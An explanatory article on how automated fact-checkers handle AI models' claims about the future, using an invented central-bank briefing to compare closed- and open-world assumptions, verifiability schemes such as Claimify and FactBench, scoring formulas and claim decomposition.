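# Checking AI Models' Claims About the Future Against Structured Knowledge

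## How claims are checked against stored knowledge, and why the future is different

Automated fact-checking software looks for evidence about a statement and judges whether the statement is true, sometimes with an explanation. Researchers developed it largely to help journalists keep up with politicians and social media. Developers now also use it to check the answers of AI language models, which can contain fluent but false statements. The software splits an answer into claims, which are single statements it can check one at a time, and compares each claim with a body of evidence.

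Some checkers use ordinary prose as evidence, such as news reports or Wikipedia articles. Many instead use structured knowledge, which is information in a fixed form that a program can query or reason over, such as a knowledge graph, a database or a set of formal rules. Structured knowledge is attractive because a person can trace a verdict back to a particular record or rule. But these stores mostly record what has happened and what the rules are. Language models also make claims about what will happen, what would have happened in other circumstances and what somebody ought to do, and most of these claims have no record to check against.

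### An invented example

Suppose that in December a language model writes a briefing on a country's central bank. The bank, the briefing and the figures are all invented. The briefing contains four claims:

- (a) The central bank held its interest rate at 4% in November.
- (b) It will cut the rate in March.
- (c) Had it cut the rate in June, unemployment would have fallen.
- (d) Cutting the rate now is its best course.

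Claim (a) reports a past event. Claim (b) is a prediction, a claim about an event that comes after the model makes the claim. Claim (c) is a counterfactual claim about what would have followed if the bank had cut in June, which it did not. Claim (d) is a strategic judgment that ranks one course of action above the others, given the bank's aims and the likely responses of lenders, firms and households. The briefing presents all four with the same confidence, but a checker has to treat them differently.

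### The checking pipeline

The usual fact-checking pipeline has three stages, which *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) calls claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification. Verification produces a verdict and, in many systems, a justification for it. Systems built on language models often start by splitting a complex claim into sub-claims. In the pipeline of *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the model does this, then retrieves evidence, then uses the claim, sub-claims and evidence to produce a justification and a verdict.

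The checker first selects which statements to check. Some systems rank statements by how much the public would want to know the truth. Others classify them by whether available evidence could settle them, which is called verifiability classification. Guo and colleagues give two examples that fail this test: "I woke up at 7 am today", because nobody can collect suitable evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful", because it is subjective. Definitions of "checkable" differ, and some exclude most predictions. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), for example, uses a prompt that accepts a speculative statement about the future only if it contains an explicit condition.

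The next step, decomposition, splits a sentence or answer into smaller claims. Claim (a) becomes two claims: the rate was 4% before the November meeting, and it was 4% after. The checker then looks for evidence on each, using a method that depends on the store.

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a graph whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. For the central bank, one triple might be (November meeting, rate set, 4%). The meeting is an entity here because a triple such as (central bank, interest rate, 4%) doesn't show when the rate applied. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a review of formal methods in fact-checking, sums up this weakness as "Triples are timeless; claims are not." Some graphs address it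 by attaching time stamps to their triples.

A database can hold the same information as rows in a table:

| Meeting | Rate before | Rate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October | 4% | 4% |
| November | 4% | 4% |

A rule engine is a program that derives conclusions from facts and formal rules. One such rule could be "if the rate after a meeting equals the rate before it, the bank held its rate at that meeting". The engine starts from the stored facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all met, and repeats until it can add nothing more. It derives from the November row that the bank held its rate, although no row contains the word "held". If a solver derives the conclusions, its guarantee covers only the formula it received, which may not capture the original sentence.

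Finally, the checker gives a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". These three labels became standard with *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators labelled by comparing them with Wikipedia. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because most systems assume their evidence is correct. If a clerk typed the November rate wrongly, the checker will mark as supported any false claim that matches the error.

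A record can differ from a claim without refuting it. Thorne and colleagues told annotators that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person may hold two citizenships. If the briefing had put the November rate at 4.25%, the stored rate of 4% would refute it, but only given the further knowledge that a central bank meeting sets just one rate.

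### When the store holds no record

To check claim (b) in December, the checker searches for the March decision and finds no record of it. The conclusion it may draw depends on its convention for missing facts. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) named the two main conventions.

Under the closed-world assumption, a program that cannot prove a simple positive statement from its store treats the statement as false. This suits stores that are kept complete. In a textbook example from the University of Texas at Austin, a company searches its order database for recent orders from a supplier, finds none, and concludes that there were none. The inference is sound as long as the company's order entry works properly.

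Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown. Large general knowledge graphs normally follow this convention because nobody expects them to be complete. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) uses a small store of facts about Marie Curie that lists her as a citizen of Poland. If the question is whether she was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is "no", which is correct, and the open-world answer is "unknown". But the store also lacks her Russian and French citizenships, and a closed-world "no" would be wrong for those. Under the open-world assumption, however, a store of only positive facts can never give the answer "no". In an example from *Machine Knowledge* (2020), the question whether Bob Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu therefore gets a "maybe".

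The two conventions give different verdicts on the March prediction from the same data. An open-world checker returns "not enough information", while a closed-world checker returns "refuted". By the same reasoning, the closed-world checker also refutes "the bank will hold its rate in March" and "the bank will raise its rate in March", although a March meeting has to end in a cut, a hold or a raise. A rule engine that defines a hold as a meeting with no recorded change would instead support the claim that the bank will hold, with an empty table as its only evidence.

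The closed-world assumption is still useful for November. If the list of decisions is complete up to December, the lack of a November cut refutes the claim that the bank cut then. The local closed-world assumption is a mixed convention that treats missing facts as false only in those parts of the store that someone has declared complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) illustrates all three conventions with a software service that may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that the service passed its tests but contains nothing on approval. The claim that it may go live is then unknown under the open-world assumption and false under the closed-world assumption. Under the local convention, the claim is false if the instructions list permission to go live among the complete relations, and unknown if they do not.

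The scheme closes whole relations at a time, which would be too coarse for the central bank. Declaring "rate decisions" complete would close the list for March along with November. The declaration needs a date, so that the list counts as closed up to the last update and open after that.

When a language model interprets the search results, stating the right convention may not be enough. Belardinelli and colleagues gave six models 960 small problems with the convention stated in the prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of them correctly. But in the scenarios where the correct answer depends on the convention, it got all three versions right only 77.4% of the time, and its typical mistake was to answer "unknown" where the correct answer under the local rule was "false". That error is fairly harmless for predictions. Mistral Small also made the dangerous error of treating missing facts as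 false in parts of the store that the prompt had left open. Llama 4 Maverick got 99.3% of the same scenarios right, so a language model can do this task well.

### Whether a prediction is already true

Calling a claim "unknown" suggests that there is something to know. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether there is for claims like (b), which they call future contingents because they concern future events that may or may not occur.

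The classic case is Aristotle's sea battle, from chapter 9 of *De Interpretatione*. If the sentence "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is true today, the argument goes, then the battle is already settled and nobody can prevent it. If the sentence is false today, the battle is impossible. Since the battle is neither unavoidable nor impossible, Aristotle, on the common reading, concluded that the sentence is not yet either true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* stresses that the problem "concerns truth rather than knowledge". On this reading, "there was a sea battle yesterday" differs from the sentence about tomorrow because it is already true or false, even if nobody knows which.

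The logician Jan Łukasiewicz turned the idea into a formal system in the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Future Contingents* recounts that he wanted to avoid fatalism and so gave future contingents a third truth value, neither true nor false. In his logic, "either the bank will cut in March or it will not" is indeterminate because both halves are, though most people would call it certain. A later theory, supervaluationism, avoids this result by counting a sentence as true if it holds in every possible future and false if it holds in none. The bank cuts in some futures and not in others, so the prediction that it will cut is neither true nor false, but the either-or sentence holds in all of them and is therefore true.

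The rival view is that the prediction is already true or false, and people do not know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* traces this view to the fourteenth-century logicians William of Ockham and Richard of Lavenham. They were responding to the fatalist argument that if the bank will cut in March, then it was already true yesterday that it would, and since nobody can change the past, nobody can prevent the cut. Ockham and Lavenham replied that people still have power over some truths about the past, because what was true yesterday about March depends on what the bank goes on to do. On this view, one of the many possible futures is the true one, and Lavenham held that God knows it.

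Neither view helps a checker. If Łukasiewicz was right, in December there is no fact about the March decision for any store to record. If Ockham was right, there is such a fact, but stores get their contents from announcements, minutes and statistics, and none of these will include the decision before the bank makes it. The checker may well have evidence that makes a cut likely, such as falling inflation, but it does not have the outcome. A law that forbade any rate change before April would settle the matter early, but then a March cut would not be an open possibility. "Not enough information" therefore describes the checker's evidence and should not be mistaken for Łukasiewicz's third truth value.

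The dispute affects what it means to call a store incomplete. Razniewski and colleagues define completeness by comparison with an imaginary ideal store that contains every true statement about its subject. On Łukasiewicz's view, the ideal store in December has no entry for the March decision, so a real store is not incomplete for lacking one. On Ockham's view, the ideal store already has that entry, so a real store without it is incomplete, even though no search in December would find the missing fact.

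### Three reasons for a missing verdict

The remedy for a missing verdict depends on why it is missing. The event may not have happened yet, as when a claim about the March decision is checked in December, and then the only remedy is to wait. The store may be incomplete, for example, if the bank held its rate in November but nobody has entered the decision. Razniewski and colleagues list several causes of such gaps, including incomplete sources, documents that programs cannot reach, and errors in extracting facts from text. The remedy is a better store or a wider search. Or the claim may be too vague. If the briefing had predicted only that the bank "will become more supportive", waiting or adding data would not produce a verdict until someone decided what counts as support and by when.

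Many systems put all three under one label. *Fact-check?* (2026) asked the AI search service Perplexity to judge social-media posts, with instructions to use "cannot determine" only for opinions, jokes, predictions and real claims without adequate evidence. Other schemes separate vague claims from the rest. The prompt in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) has a separate "ambiguous" label for statements that sound factual but lack a crucial detail or a timeframe. Thorne and colleagues discarded 6.63% of their claims as too vague or ambiguous, though their "not enough information" label still covers claims too general for Wikipedia to settle.

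Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, took more care than most because their subject was the future. They collected forward-looking claims from the documents that companies file before selling shares to the public, and human annotators judged 1,000 of them against later filings. A claim could not be labelled "not delivered" before its deadline or only because evidence was missing, which prevents the closed-world mistake. However, 29.7% of the claims were labelled "indeterminate", which covers insufficient evidence, a period still running and claims that nobody could assess. A separate rating of how verifiable each claim is helps to identify vague ones, such as a promise to "revolutionize sustainable living", but it does not distinguish claims that have not reached their deadline from claims whose evidence is lost.

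A checker can also fail to reach a verdict through its own error. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker on claims about past and present facts, using small stores in which the evidence was easy to find. The checker returned "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence settled. In 33 of those cases, the model that gave the verdict had all the evidence. The model abstained in 15 of the 33, and in the other 18 automatic consistency rules overturned its definite verdict. The label alone is therefore weak evidence that anything is missing from the store, let alone that the event lies in the future.

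Claims (c) and (d) don't fit the three reasons well. The bank never made the June cut, so waiting will not reveal its effect on unemployment, and even a complete record of every decision would not show which decision is best. The prediction in claim (b) is easier in this respect, because the March meeting will eventually produce a record. The checker must then revisit its earlier verdict, but existing methods offer little guidance on how to do this. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found none that formally specifies how to correct a published verdict when new evidence arrives.

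## Deciding which statements can be checked

Verifiability classification is the step in which a checker decides whether it can check a statement such as "the bank will cut the rate in March." It looks for the March decision only if it accepts the statement. Some designers of these systems count predictions as claims, some discard them, and some give no instruction, which leaves the choice to an annotator or a language model.

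### Rules for speeches and tweets

During the 2015 election, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact defined a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked", but volunteers kept finding sentences they couldn't classify with this definition. In *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018), Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues replaced it with seven categories: personal experience, a quantity in the past or present, correlation or causation, current laws or rules, prediction, another type of claim, and not a claim. Eighty volunteers applied these categories to subtitles from four political television programmes. Most annotators agreed on a category for 4,080 sentences, of which 181 (4.4%) were predictions. An economic briefing would probably contain more predictions.

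The team tried two ways of merging the categories into "claim" and "not a claim". They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Alpha was 0.70 when the team counted only quantities as claims and set predictions and personal experience aside. It was 0.53 when they also counted causal claims, laws and predictions. Full Fact chose the broader version because its fact-checkers did not want to miss claims. That version added causal claims and laws as well as predictions, so predictions alone do not explain the lower alpha. But annotators did find predictions hard to classify. When one annotator chose "prediction" and another disagreed, the other most often chose "not a claim".

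Konstantinovskiy and colleagues also trained a program to assign the categories and measured its performance on each with the F1 score, which combines the share of the program's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found. F1 was 0.79 for quantities and 0.37 for predictions, and the program found only 27% of the predictions. It had fewer than 200 examples to learn from and predates the language models that now do this work, so its results are little evidence of how well current systems perform. Still, the average F1 over all seven categories was 0.70, and a reader given only that average could not have known how many predictions the program missed.

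Newer work has often measured something other than how well classifiers identify predictions. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025) reused Full Fact's categories, including prediction, for 4,987 sentences from the Israeli parliament. But they trained their classifiers to recognise sentences worth checking, not to tell predictions from other claims.

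Full Fact's categories also influenced a scheme for annotating tweets about COVID-19. In *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media*, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) first asked annotators whether a tweet contained a verifiable factual claim, which could be "a verifiable prediction about the future". They found the question very easy to annotate. But the wording is circular, because annotators must already know which predictions are verifiable.

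Other projects look for claims that are worth a fact-checker's time, a property called check-worthiness. The best-known is CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks for claim-detection software that began in 2018. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used the 2021 CheckThat! labels to show that check-worthiness and verifiability don't always coincide. A tweet reporting that Italy's prime minister had announced a national lockdown was easy to verify, but was labelled "not check-worthy". A tweet accusing Democrats and the media of using the virus for political gain was labelled "check-worthy", although no evidence could settle their motives. Likewise, a vague prediction of economic collapse interests far more people than a precise forecast of next month's interest rate, but is much harder to check.

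AFaCTA uses a language model to label sentences for verifiability. The model first gives a quick yes or no. It then extracts any fact in the sentence, reasons about whether the fact is verifiable, and assigns it to a category. Finally, it writes an argument for each side, and two further calls to the model pick the better argument, with the order of the arguments swapped between calls. The first two steps count for one vote each, and the two final judgments for half a vote each. AFaCTA labels a sentence a factual claim if it gets more than 1.5 of the three votes.

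One of AFaCTA's categories of fact covers specific plans and predictions. Ni and colleagues call a statement verifiable if it gives enough detail to guide a fact-checker's search. In speeches by US governors, they judged "We are finally going to fix the darn roads" verifiable, but not a pledge about "ensuring society provides a hand up when people need help". They also leaned towards accepting a promise that a state's roads would be "the envy of the nation", since a checker could compare them with roads elsewhere. Neither promise about roads has a deadline, so a fact-checker who knew where to look would still not know when to look, and a governor could answer any criticism by saying the work was not finished.

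### Rules for the answers of language models

VeriScore, a 2024 method for scoring long answers, has a narrower definition. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under this definition, a verifiable claim describes a single event or state that a checker can compare with reliable sources such as Wikipedia. The definition excludes personal experiences, opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions, advice and instructions, so it rules out claim (c), about a June cut that never happened, and claim (d), about the bank's best course. It does not mention predictions. A March rate cut is a single event, but no reliable source can confirm it in December. If the claim is checked anyway, VeriScore can only label it "supported" or "unsupported", and it makes the closed-world mistake of choosing "unsupported" when a search finds no March decision.

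*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem with a third label, "undecidable". The benchmark contains 1,000 user requests that tend to draw errors from language models. Its checking pipeline splits each answer into units and sorts them into types such as fact, claim, instruction and question. It searches the web for evidence only on facts and claims, and labels each one supported, unsupported (meaning that the evidence contradicts it) or undecidable. Predictions have no type of their own, but they would probably count as claims, which cover statements of a position or viewpoint, and be labelled undecidable.

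*Think Through Uncertainty* includes a prompt that it credits to FactBench. The prompt requires a factual assertion about the past or present, but it also accepts predictions that contain a condition.

Claimify (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025, *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*) is a newer method for extracting claims from model answers. Its definition of a verifiable fact comes from AFaCTA, but it treats speculation about the future as unverifiable. The table compares the schemes and shows how each would classify claim (b). The last column is inferred from the published rules, not from tests.

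| Scheme | Material | Rule for predictions | "The bank will cut the rate in March" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Konstantinovskiy and colleagues | Political television | Count as claims | Accepted |
| Alam and colleagues | Tweets on COVID-19 | Count if "verifiable" | Up to the annotator |
| Ni and colleagues (AFaCTA) | Political speeches, tweets | Count if specific | Probably accepted |
| VeriScore | Model answers | Not mentioned; hypotheticals and advice excluded | Unclear |
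| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (FactBench pipeline) | Model answers | No separate type | Probably accepted, then undecidable |
| Prompt in *Think Through Uncertainty* | Model answers | Count only with a condition | Rejected |
| Metropolitansky and Larson (Claimify) | Model answers | Speculation excluded | Unclear |
| Goldin and colleagues | Parliamentary debates | Separate category | Labelled a prediction; check-worthiness judged separately |

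### How Claimify works

Claimify takes a question and a model's answer and splits the answer into sentences. It gives a language model each sentence with some of the surrounding text, because a list item such as "investing in renewable energy" may be advice or a report of what a company did, depending on the line that introduces the list.

In the next stage, called Selection, the model checks whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It can discard the sentence, keep it whole, or rewrite it without the unverifiable parts. The model does this three times, and the sentence goes forward only if the model finds verifiable content at least twice. One sentence in the test data described organisms threatened by logging, mining, grazing and climate change, and added that they might not survive much longer without conservation efforts. Claimify kept the threats and cut the part about survival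 as speculative. It would probably treat "the bank held its rate in November and could cut it in March" the same way, keeping the November decision and removing the possible cut in March.

The Disambiguation stage identifies words or grammar with more than one possible meaning. If a group of readers would probably agree on the right meaning from the context, the model rewrites the sentence to make that meaning clear. Otherwise, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. It discarded one sentence that attributed to CNN the view that solar power could become the main source of US electricity in as little as ten years, partly because the text didn't show when the ten years began. The sentence had passed Selection despite its "could", perhaps because the attribution to CNN was checkable.

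In the last stage, decomposition, Claimify splits each remaining sentence into separate claims that make sense on their own. It puts any context it adds in square brackets so that readers can see which words it inferred.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with human judgments on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators labelled whether each of the answers' 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.44 in a first practice round and 0.72 in the final round. It was 0.86 on sentences whose two annotators were both confident. Labels from one annotator, who co-wrote the study, settled most of the disagreements, so the comparison may favour Claimify a little.

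Under the guidelines, annotators had to judge whether a sentence could be verified, not whether evidence for it existed. The guidelines listed speculation about the future as unverifiable content, with examples such as "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare". That sentence is vague, hedged and about the future, so it is unclear which of these properties makes it unverifiable. "The bank will cut the rate in March" is also about the future, but it is neither vague nor hedged. One annotator could reject it because it concerns the future, while another could accept it because a fact-checker would know which announcement to read.

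The study also ran five other methods on the same sentences, all with GPT-4o. The accuracy figures cover 5,900 sentences, excluding malformed sentences and those that Claimify had found ambiguous. People found a factual claim in 63% of the 5,900.

| Method | Sentences in which it found a claim | Agreement with human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VeriScore | 40.4% | 79.0% |
| Claimify | 58.3% | 91.8% |
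| AFaCTA | 70.9% | 81.6% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 71.5% | 81.5% |
| DnD | 96.5% | 63.7% |
| SAFE | 98.7% | 65.0% |

VeriScore found claims in about 2,600 sentences and SAFE in about 6,400. Much of the gap arises because SAFE, like DnD, has no instructions for sentences without factual claims, so it extracts something from almost every sentence, including advice and guesses. VeriScore rarely extracts claims from sentences that have none, but it misses about a third of the sentences that people thought had one. Two factuality scores for the same answer may therefore differ because the methods checked different statements. The study has no separate figures for predictions, so even Claimify's 91.8% does not show how well it handles them.

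### Does a condition make a forecast checkable?

The conditional rule in *Think Through Uncertainty* would change which forecasts a checker accepts. One of the prompt's examples of a verifiable claim is that gold could become cheaper if people stopped wanting it for jewellery. The stated reason is that the condition lets a judge assess whether the claim is logically consistent and plausible.

A condition often reveals the reasoning behind a forecast, and evidence can bear on that reasoning. For example, economists have data on what happens to prices when demand falls. But those data support a general claim about demand and prices, which belongs in Full Fact's "correlation or causation" category. They don't show what the price of gold will do, and even an entirely plausible forecast can turn out wrong.

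Adding a condition usually makes the outcome harder to check. The rule accepts "if inflation falls below 2%, the bank could cut its rate" but rejects claim (b), which anyone can settle in March by reading the bank's announcement. The conditional version may never be tested, because if inflation stays above 2%, nothing the bank does counts for or against it. Even if inflation falls below 2%, "could" is compatible with a cut, a hold or a rise.

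A claim can also satisfy the rule without adding any information. "If nothing unexpected happens, the bank will cut its rate in March" contains a condition, but it is harder to check than the same claim without one, because a forecaster can blame any failure on something unexpected. *Think Through Uncertainty* uses the prompt in training and rewards a model for the share of its claims that pass, which creates an incentive to add such conditions.

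Other systems apply nearly the opposite rule. Claimify cut the prediction that organisms might not survive "without conservation efforts", even though the prediction is conditional. VeriScore's definition excludes hypotheticals. *Think Through Uncertainty* nevertheless uses VeriScore to check its claims against web evidence, so a conditional forecast can meet one component's definition of "verifiable" but not another's.

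Some conditional claims can be checked immediately because the conclusion follows from the condition and the stored facts. For example, "If the bank's next rate change is a cut, its rate will fall below 4%" follows from the current rate of 4% and the meaning of "cut". A rule engine can derive it in December without knowing what the bank will do. Most conditional forecasts, including the one about gold, cannot be checked this way.

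### What makes a forecast checkable

A better test would require a date, a measurable event, and a source that will show whether the event happened. Questions for forecasting contests need much the same things.

A checker needs the date in a forecast to know when to look and when a missing event starts to count against the forecast. "The bank will cut its rate" can never be proved false, because a cut may always come later. Adding "in March" fixes that, provided the checker knows that the briefing dates from December and refers to the following March. Claimify discarded the sentence about solar power partly for lack of this information. A checker can prevent the problem by storing the date of an answer with every claim it extracts.

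An event is measurable if observers can agree on whether it happened. Claim (b) is true if the rate is lower after the March meeting than before it. Rewriting the claim as "the rate will be below 4% after the March meeting" would change its meaning, because a cut to below 4% in February followed by a hold in March would make the new version true and the original false. Claims that something "could" or "may" happen can't be checked this way, because no outcome contradicts them. One outcome can't refute a 70% forecast of a cut either, but a checker can score many such forecasts together.

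The source matters when two records might disagree. Suppose the briefing had predicted that unemployment in March would be below 5%. The statistics office might first publish 4.9% and later revise it to 5.1%, so whether the forecast was right would depend on which figure was used. For an interest rate, the obvious source is the bank's own announcement.

The source that will settle a forecast is different from any source the forecaster cites in support. One of Full Fact's examples of a prediction reported the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, as saying that school funding would have fallen by 5% in real terms by 2019. The sentence gives a date, a quantity and a source, but that source is the forecaster. Somebody still has to choose the spending figures and the measure of inflation that will decide whether the forecast was right. Goldin and colleagues record time expressions,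 the precision of quantities and any source a speaker cites, so annotators can already mark much of what the test needs, but they would also have to record the source that will settle the forecast.

Few writers state all three, so a test that required them would reject many useful forecasts. A looser test, based on Claimify's standard for ambiguity, would accept a forecast if a group of readers would probably agree on the missing details. Most readers would agree that the bank's announcement settles claim (b), even though the briefing does not say so, but they would not agree on what would make roads the envy of the nation.

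Claim (b) passes this test but can't be checked in December. A classifier with only two labels has to call it verifiable, which sends the checker looking for a record that doesn't exist yet, or unverifiable, which means it never gets checked. Three labels would work better: checkable now, checkable from a stated date, and not checkable as worded. Claim (b) would get the second label, with the date of the March meeting attached. Claim (c) would get the third, even though it has a date and a measurable quantity, because no record of its outcome will ever exist.

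### What forecasts do to a score

The treatment of forecasts also affects how accurate an answer appears to be. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues score each answer with the formula

H = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(verifiable claims)

where lower is better. They used a square root so that a long list of correct statements would not hide a few errors.

Suppose an answer contains six correct facts and four forecasts about dates that have not arrived. A checker could drop the forecasts, count them as undecidable, or count them as unsupported. FactBench would not count them as unsupported, since no evidence contradicts them, but a checker with only two labels may do so.

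| Treatment of the four forecasts | Verifiable claims | Calculation | H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped | 6 | 0 / √6 | 0 |
| Undecidable | 10 | (0.5 × 4) / √10 | 0.63 |
| Unsupported | 10 | 4 / √10 | 1.26 |

For comparison, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 on their hardest requests. Average scores ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o, the best, to 0.93 for Llama 3.1 405B, the worst. An answer with no known error could get a perfect score, a score close to GPT-4o's average, or a score worse than every model's average. If the forecasts are counted as undecidable, the answer would need 36 correct facts instead of six to halve its score.

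The weight of 0.5 comes from a manual check in which annotators examined 570 undecidable units from 100 answers and judged 57% of them factual and 43% not. Counting each unit as half an error is therefore roughly right on average. Nobody can check forecasts this way before their outcomes are known, so giving them the same weight amounts to guessing that half of them will fail. If two of the four forecasts do fail, the final score will be 2/√10, or 0.63, the same as when all four count as undecidable. But the half weight penalizes a model too much if its forecasts come true nine times in ten, and too little if they usually fail. Dropping the forecasts doesn't distinguish these two models either, because both then get a perfect score.

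A checker that labels forecasts separately can avoid choosing among these treatments by scoring only the six facts and listing the four forecasts beside the score as pending, each with a date for checking it again.

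## Splitting a forecast into smaller claims

Before a checker can list a forecast as pending, it has to separate the forecast from the facts, reasons and conditions in the same sentence. Decomposition, or splitting the sentence into smaller claims, can do this. It works well for a list of facts, but splitting a forecast can change what the writer claimed or make the forecast look verified when the checker has confirmed only the facts around it.

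### Which splits preserve truth

"The bank held its rate in October and November" is true exactly when two smaller claims are true, one for each month. A checker can look up each month and combine the results. *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states this rule formally. Its system, GraphFC, turns a claim into triples and marks it true only if every triple is true. It stops at the first false triple, because no later result can change the verdict. A prompt in *CLATTER* (2025) applies the same rule to text: a claim counts as supported only if the source document implies every part.

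The parts must still refer to the same things. In one of GraphFC's examples, a claim mentions a woman who founded a school and another woman, Kathleen, who was its principal. The evidence shows that Elizabeth founded St Hugh's College and that Kathleen was principal of Somerville. If a splitter produces "a woman founded a school" and "Kathleen was principal of a school", both parts are true even though the claim is false. GraphFC avoids this by using one placeholder for the school in both triples, so the same school must satisfy both.

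A split preserves truth if the original sentence is true exactly when all its parts are true. If a part can be false while the original is true, the checker may refute a true sentence because of something its writer never asserted. If all the parts can be true while the original is false, the checker may support a false sentence.

| Original | Parts | If the original is true, must every part be true? | If every part is true, must the original be true? |
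| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bank held its rate in October and November | It held in October; it held in November | Yes | Yes |
| The bank cut its rate because inflation fell | Inflation fell; the bank cut its rate | Yes | No |
| The institute says the bank will cut | The institute says so; the bank will cut | No | Yes |
| If inflation falls, the bank will cut | Inflation will fall; the bank will cut | No | Yes, on the simplest logical reading of "if" |

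These examples are short enough to judge by eye. For ordinary sentences, in the works they reviewed, Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted criterion for when a split preserves truth. They suggest stating one in natural logic, which reasons over the wording of a sentence without translating it into formulas, and then testing existing splitters against it.

### Who made the forecast

Full Fact's example about school funding combines three claims: that the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) made a forecast, that funding will fall by 5% in real terms by 2019, and that government policies will cause the fall. A checker can confirm the first as soon as it finds the IFS publication, but it must wait until 2019 to check the second. Spending records alone will not settle the third.

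Konstantinovskiy and colleagues classified the sentence as a prediction, although it is worded as a report of what the IFS says. They classified a similar sentence, in which a minister said he would guarantee free movement of bankers, as a quote. Their scheme allowed only one category per sentence, so it could not record that such a sentence contains both a report and a forecast.

If a splitter leaves the sentence whole, the checker may find the IFS publication and return "supported", which a reader could take as a verdict on school funding. If it drops the words "the IFS says", it attributes to the speaker a forecast that the speaker only reported. It is safer to split the sentence into two claims with separate verdicts: that the IFS made this forecast (supported) and that funding will fall by 5% (pending until 2019). The checker must not combine these verdicts with the rule for lists, because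 if funding fell by only 3%, the forecast would be wrong but it would still be true that the IFS made it.

Metropolitansky and Larson's test for missing context compares the verdict on an extracted claim with the verdict on a version that includes all the context. It assumes that the fuller version implies the shorter one, but that assumption fails here because "The IFS says funding will fall" does not imply that funding will fall. The IFS publication supports the fuller version but does not settle whether funding will fall, a result that the test's assumption rules out.

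Sometimes the text doesn't show whose forecast it is. In the solar power sentence that Claimify discarded, "According to CNN" may apply only to the opening claim that solar power is a good climate solution, which would make the forecast the writer's own. The source also affects the date, because CNN's ten years would start when CNN published its article, and the writer's when the writer wrote the answer. If a splitter produced "solar power could dominate the US grid within ten years", readers couldn't tell that the source and start date were unclear in the original.

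### Conditions and hedges

Splitting "If inflation falls, the bank will probably cut its rate" into "inflation will fall" and "the bank will cut its rate" produces two forecasts the writer never made. The writer predicted only that a cut is likely if inflation falls.

The difference can be large. Suppose the writer gives inflation a 30% chance of falling, and gives a rate cut an 80% chance if inflation falls and a 10% chance if it does not. The overall chance of a cut is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The splitter has attributed a flat prediction of a cut to a writer who thinks a cut is unlikely. If inflation stays up and the bank holds its rate, the checker will refute both parts, although the original forecast was never tested.

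The splitting rules in *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) would probably cause this error. The program treats an adverbial clause as a sign that a claim contains more than one assertion, and cuts the claim there. In one of the paper's examples, it splits a sentence saying that a website went offline because a database crashed. This loses the causal link, but both parts are still true. Clauses that begin with "if" are also adverbial, so the same cut would turn a condition into an assertion.

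The program then checks for missing names, dates and amounts and for near-duplicate claims, so it would not detect a missing "if" or "probably". Tran and colleagues also measured whether splits kept words that express possibility or attribution. One version of the measure uses a list of 27 verbs, so it would also miss the loss of "if" or "probably". The other uses a model to check whether one sentence implies another, which might detect the loss. Scores on both were at least 0.95, but the sentences in one of their main test sets were joined with "and", "but", "because" or "so". High scores on that set are therefore weak evidence that splits keep "if".

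### Several steps with a probability each

Suppose the briefing predicts that inflation will fall by February, unemployment will rise by February, and the bank will cut its rate in March, each with a probability of 0.8. The whole forecast is right only if all three happen. The probability of that depends on how the events are related, which can't be worked out from the three probabilities alone.

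The joint probability is at most 0.8, because the three events cannot happen together more often than any one of them happens. It equals 0.8 if they always happen together. Each event has a 0.2 probability of not happening, so the probability that at least one does not happen is at most 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. The joint probability is therefore at least 0.4. It equals 0.4 if, for example, out of 100 equally likely futures, inflation does not fall in 20, unemployment does not rise in a different 20, and the bank does not cut in another 20. All three events then happen in the remaining 40.

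For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

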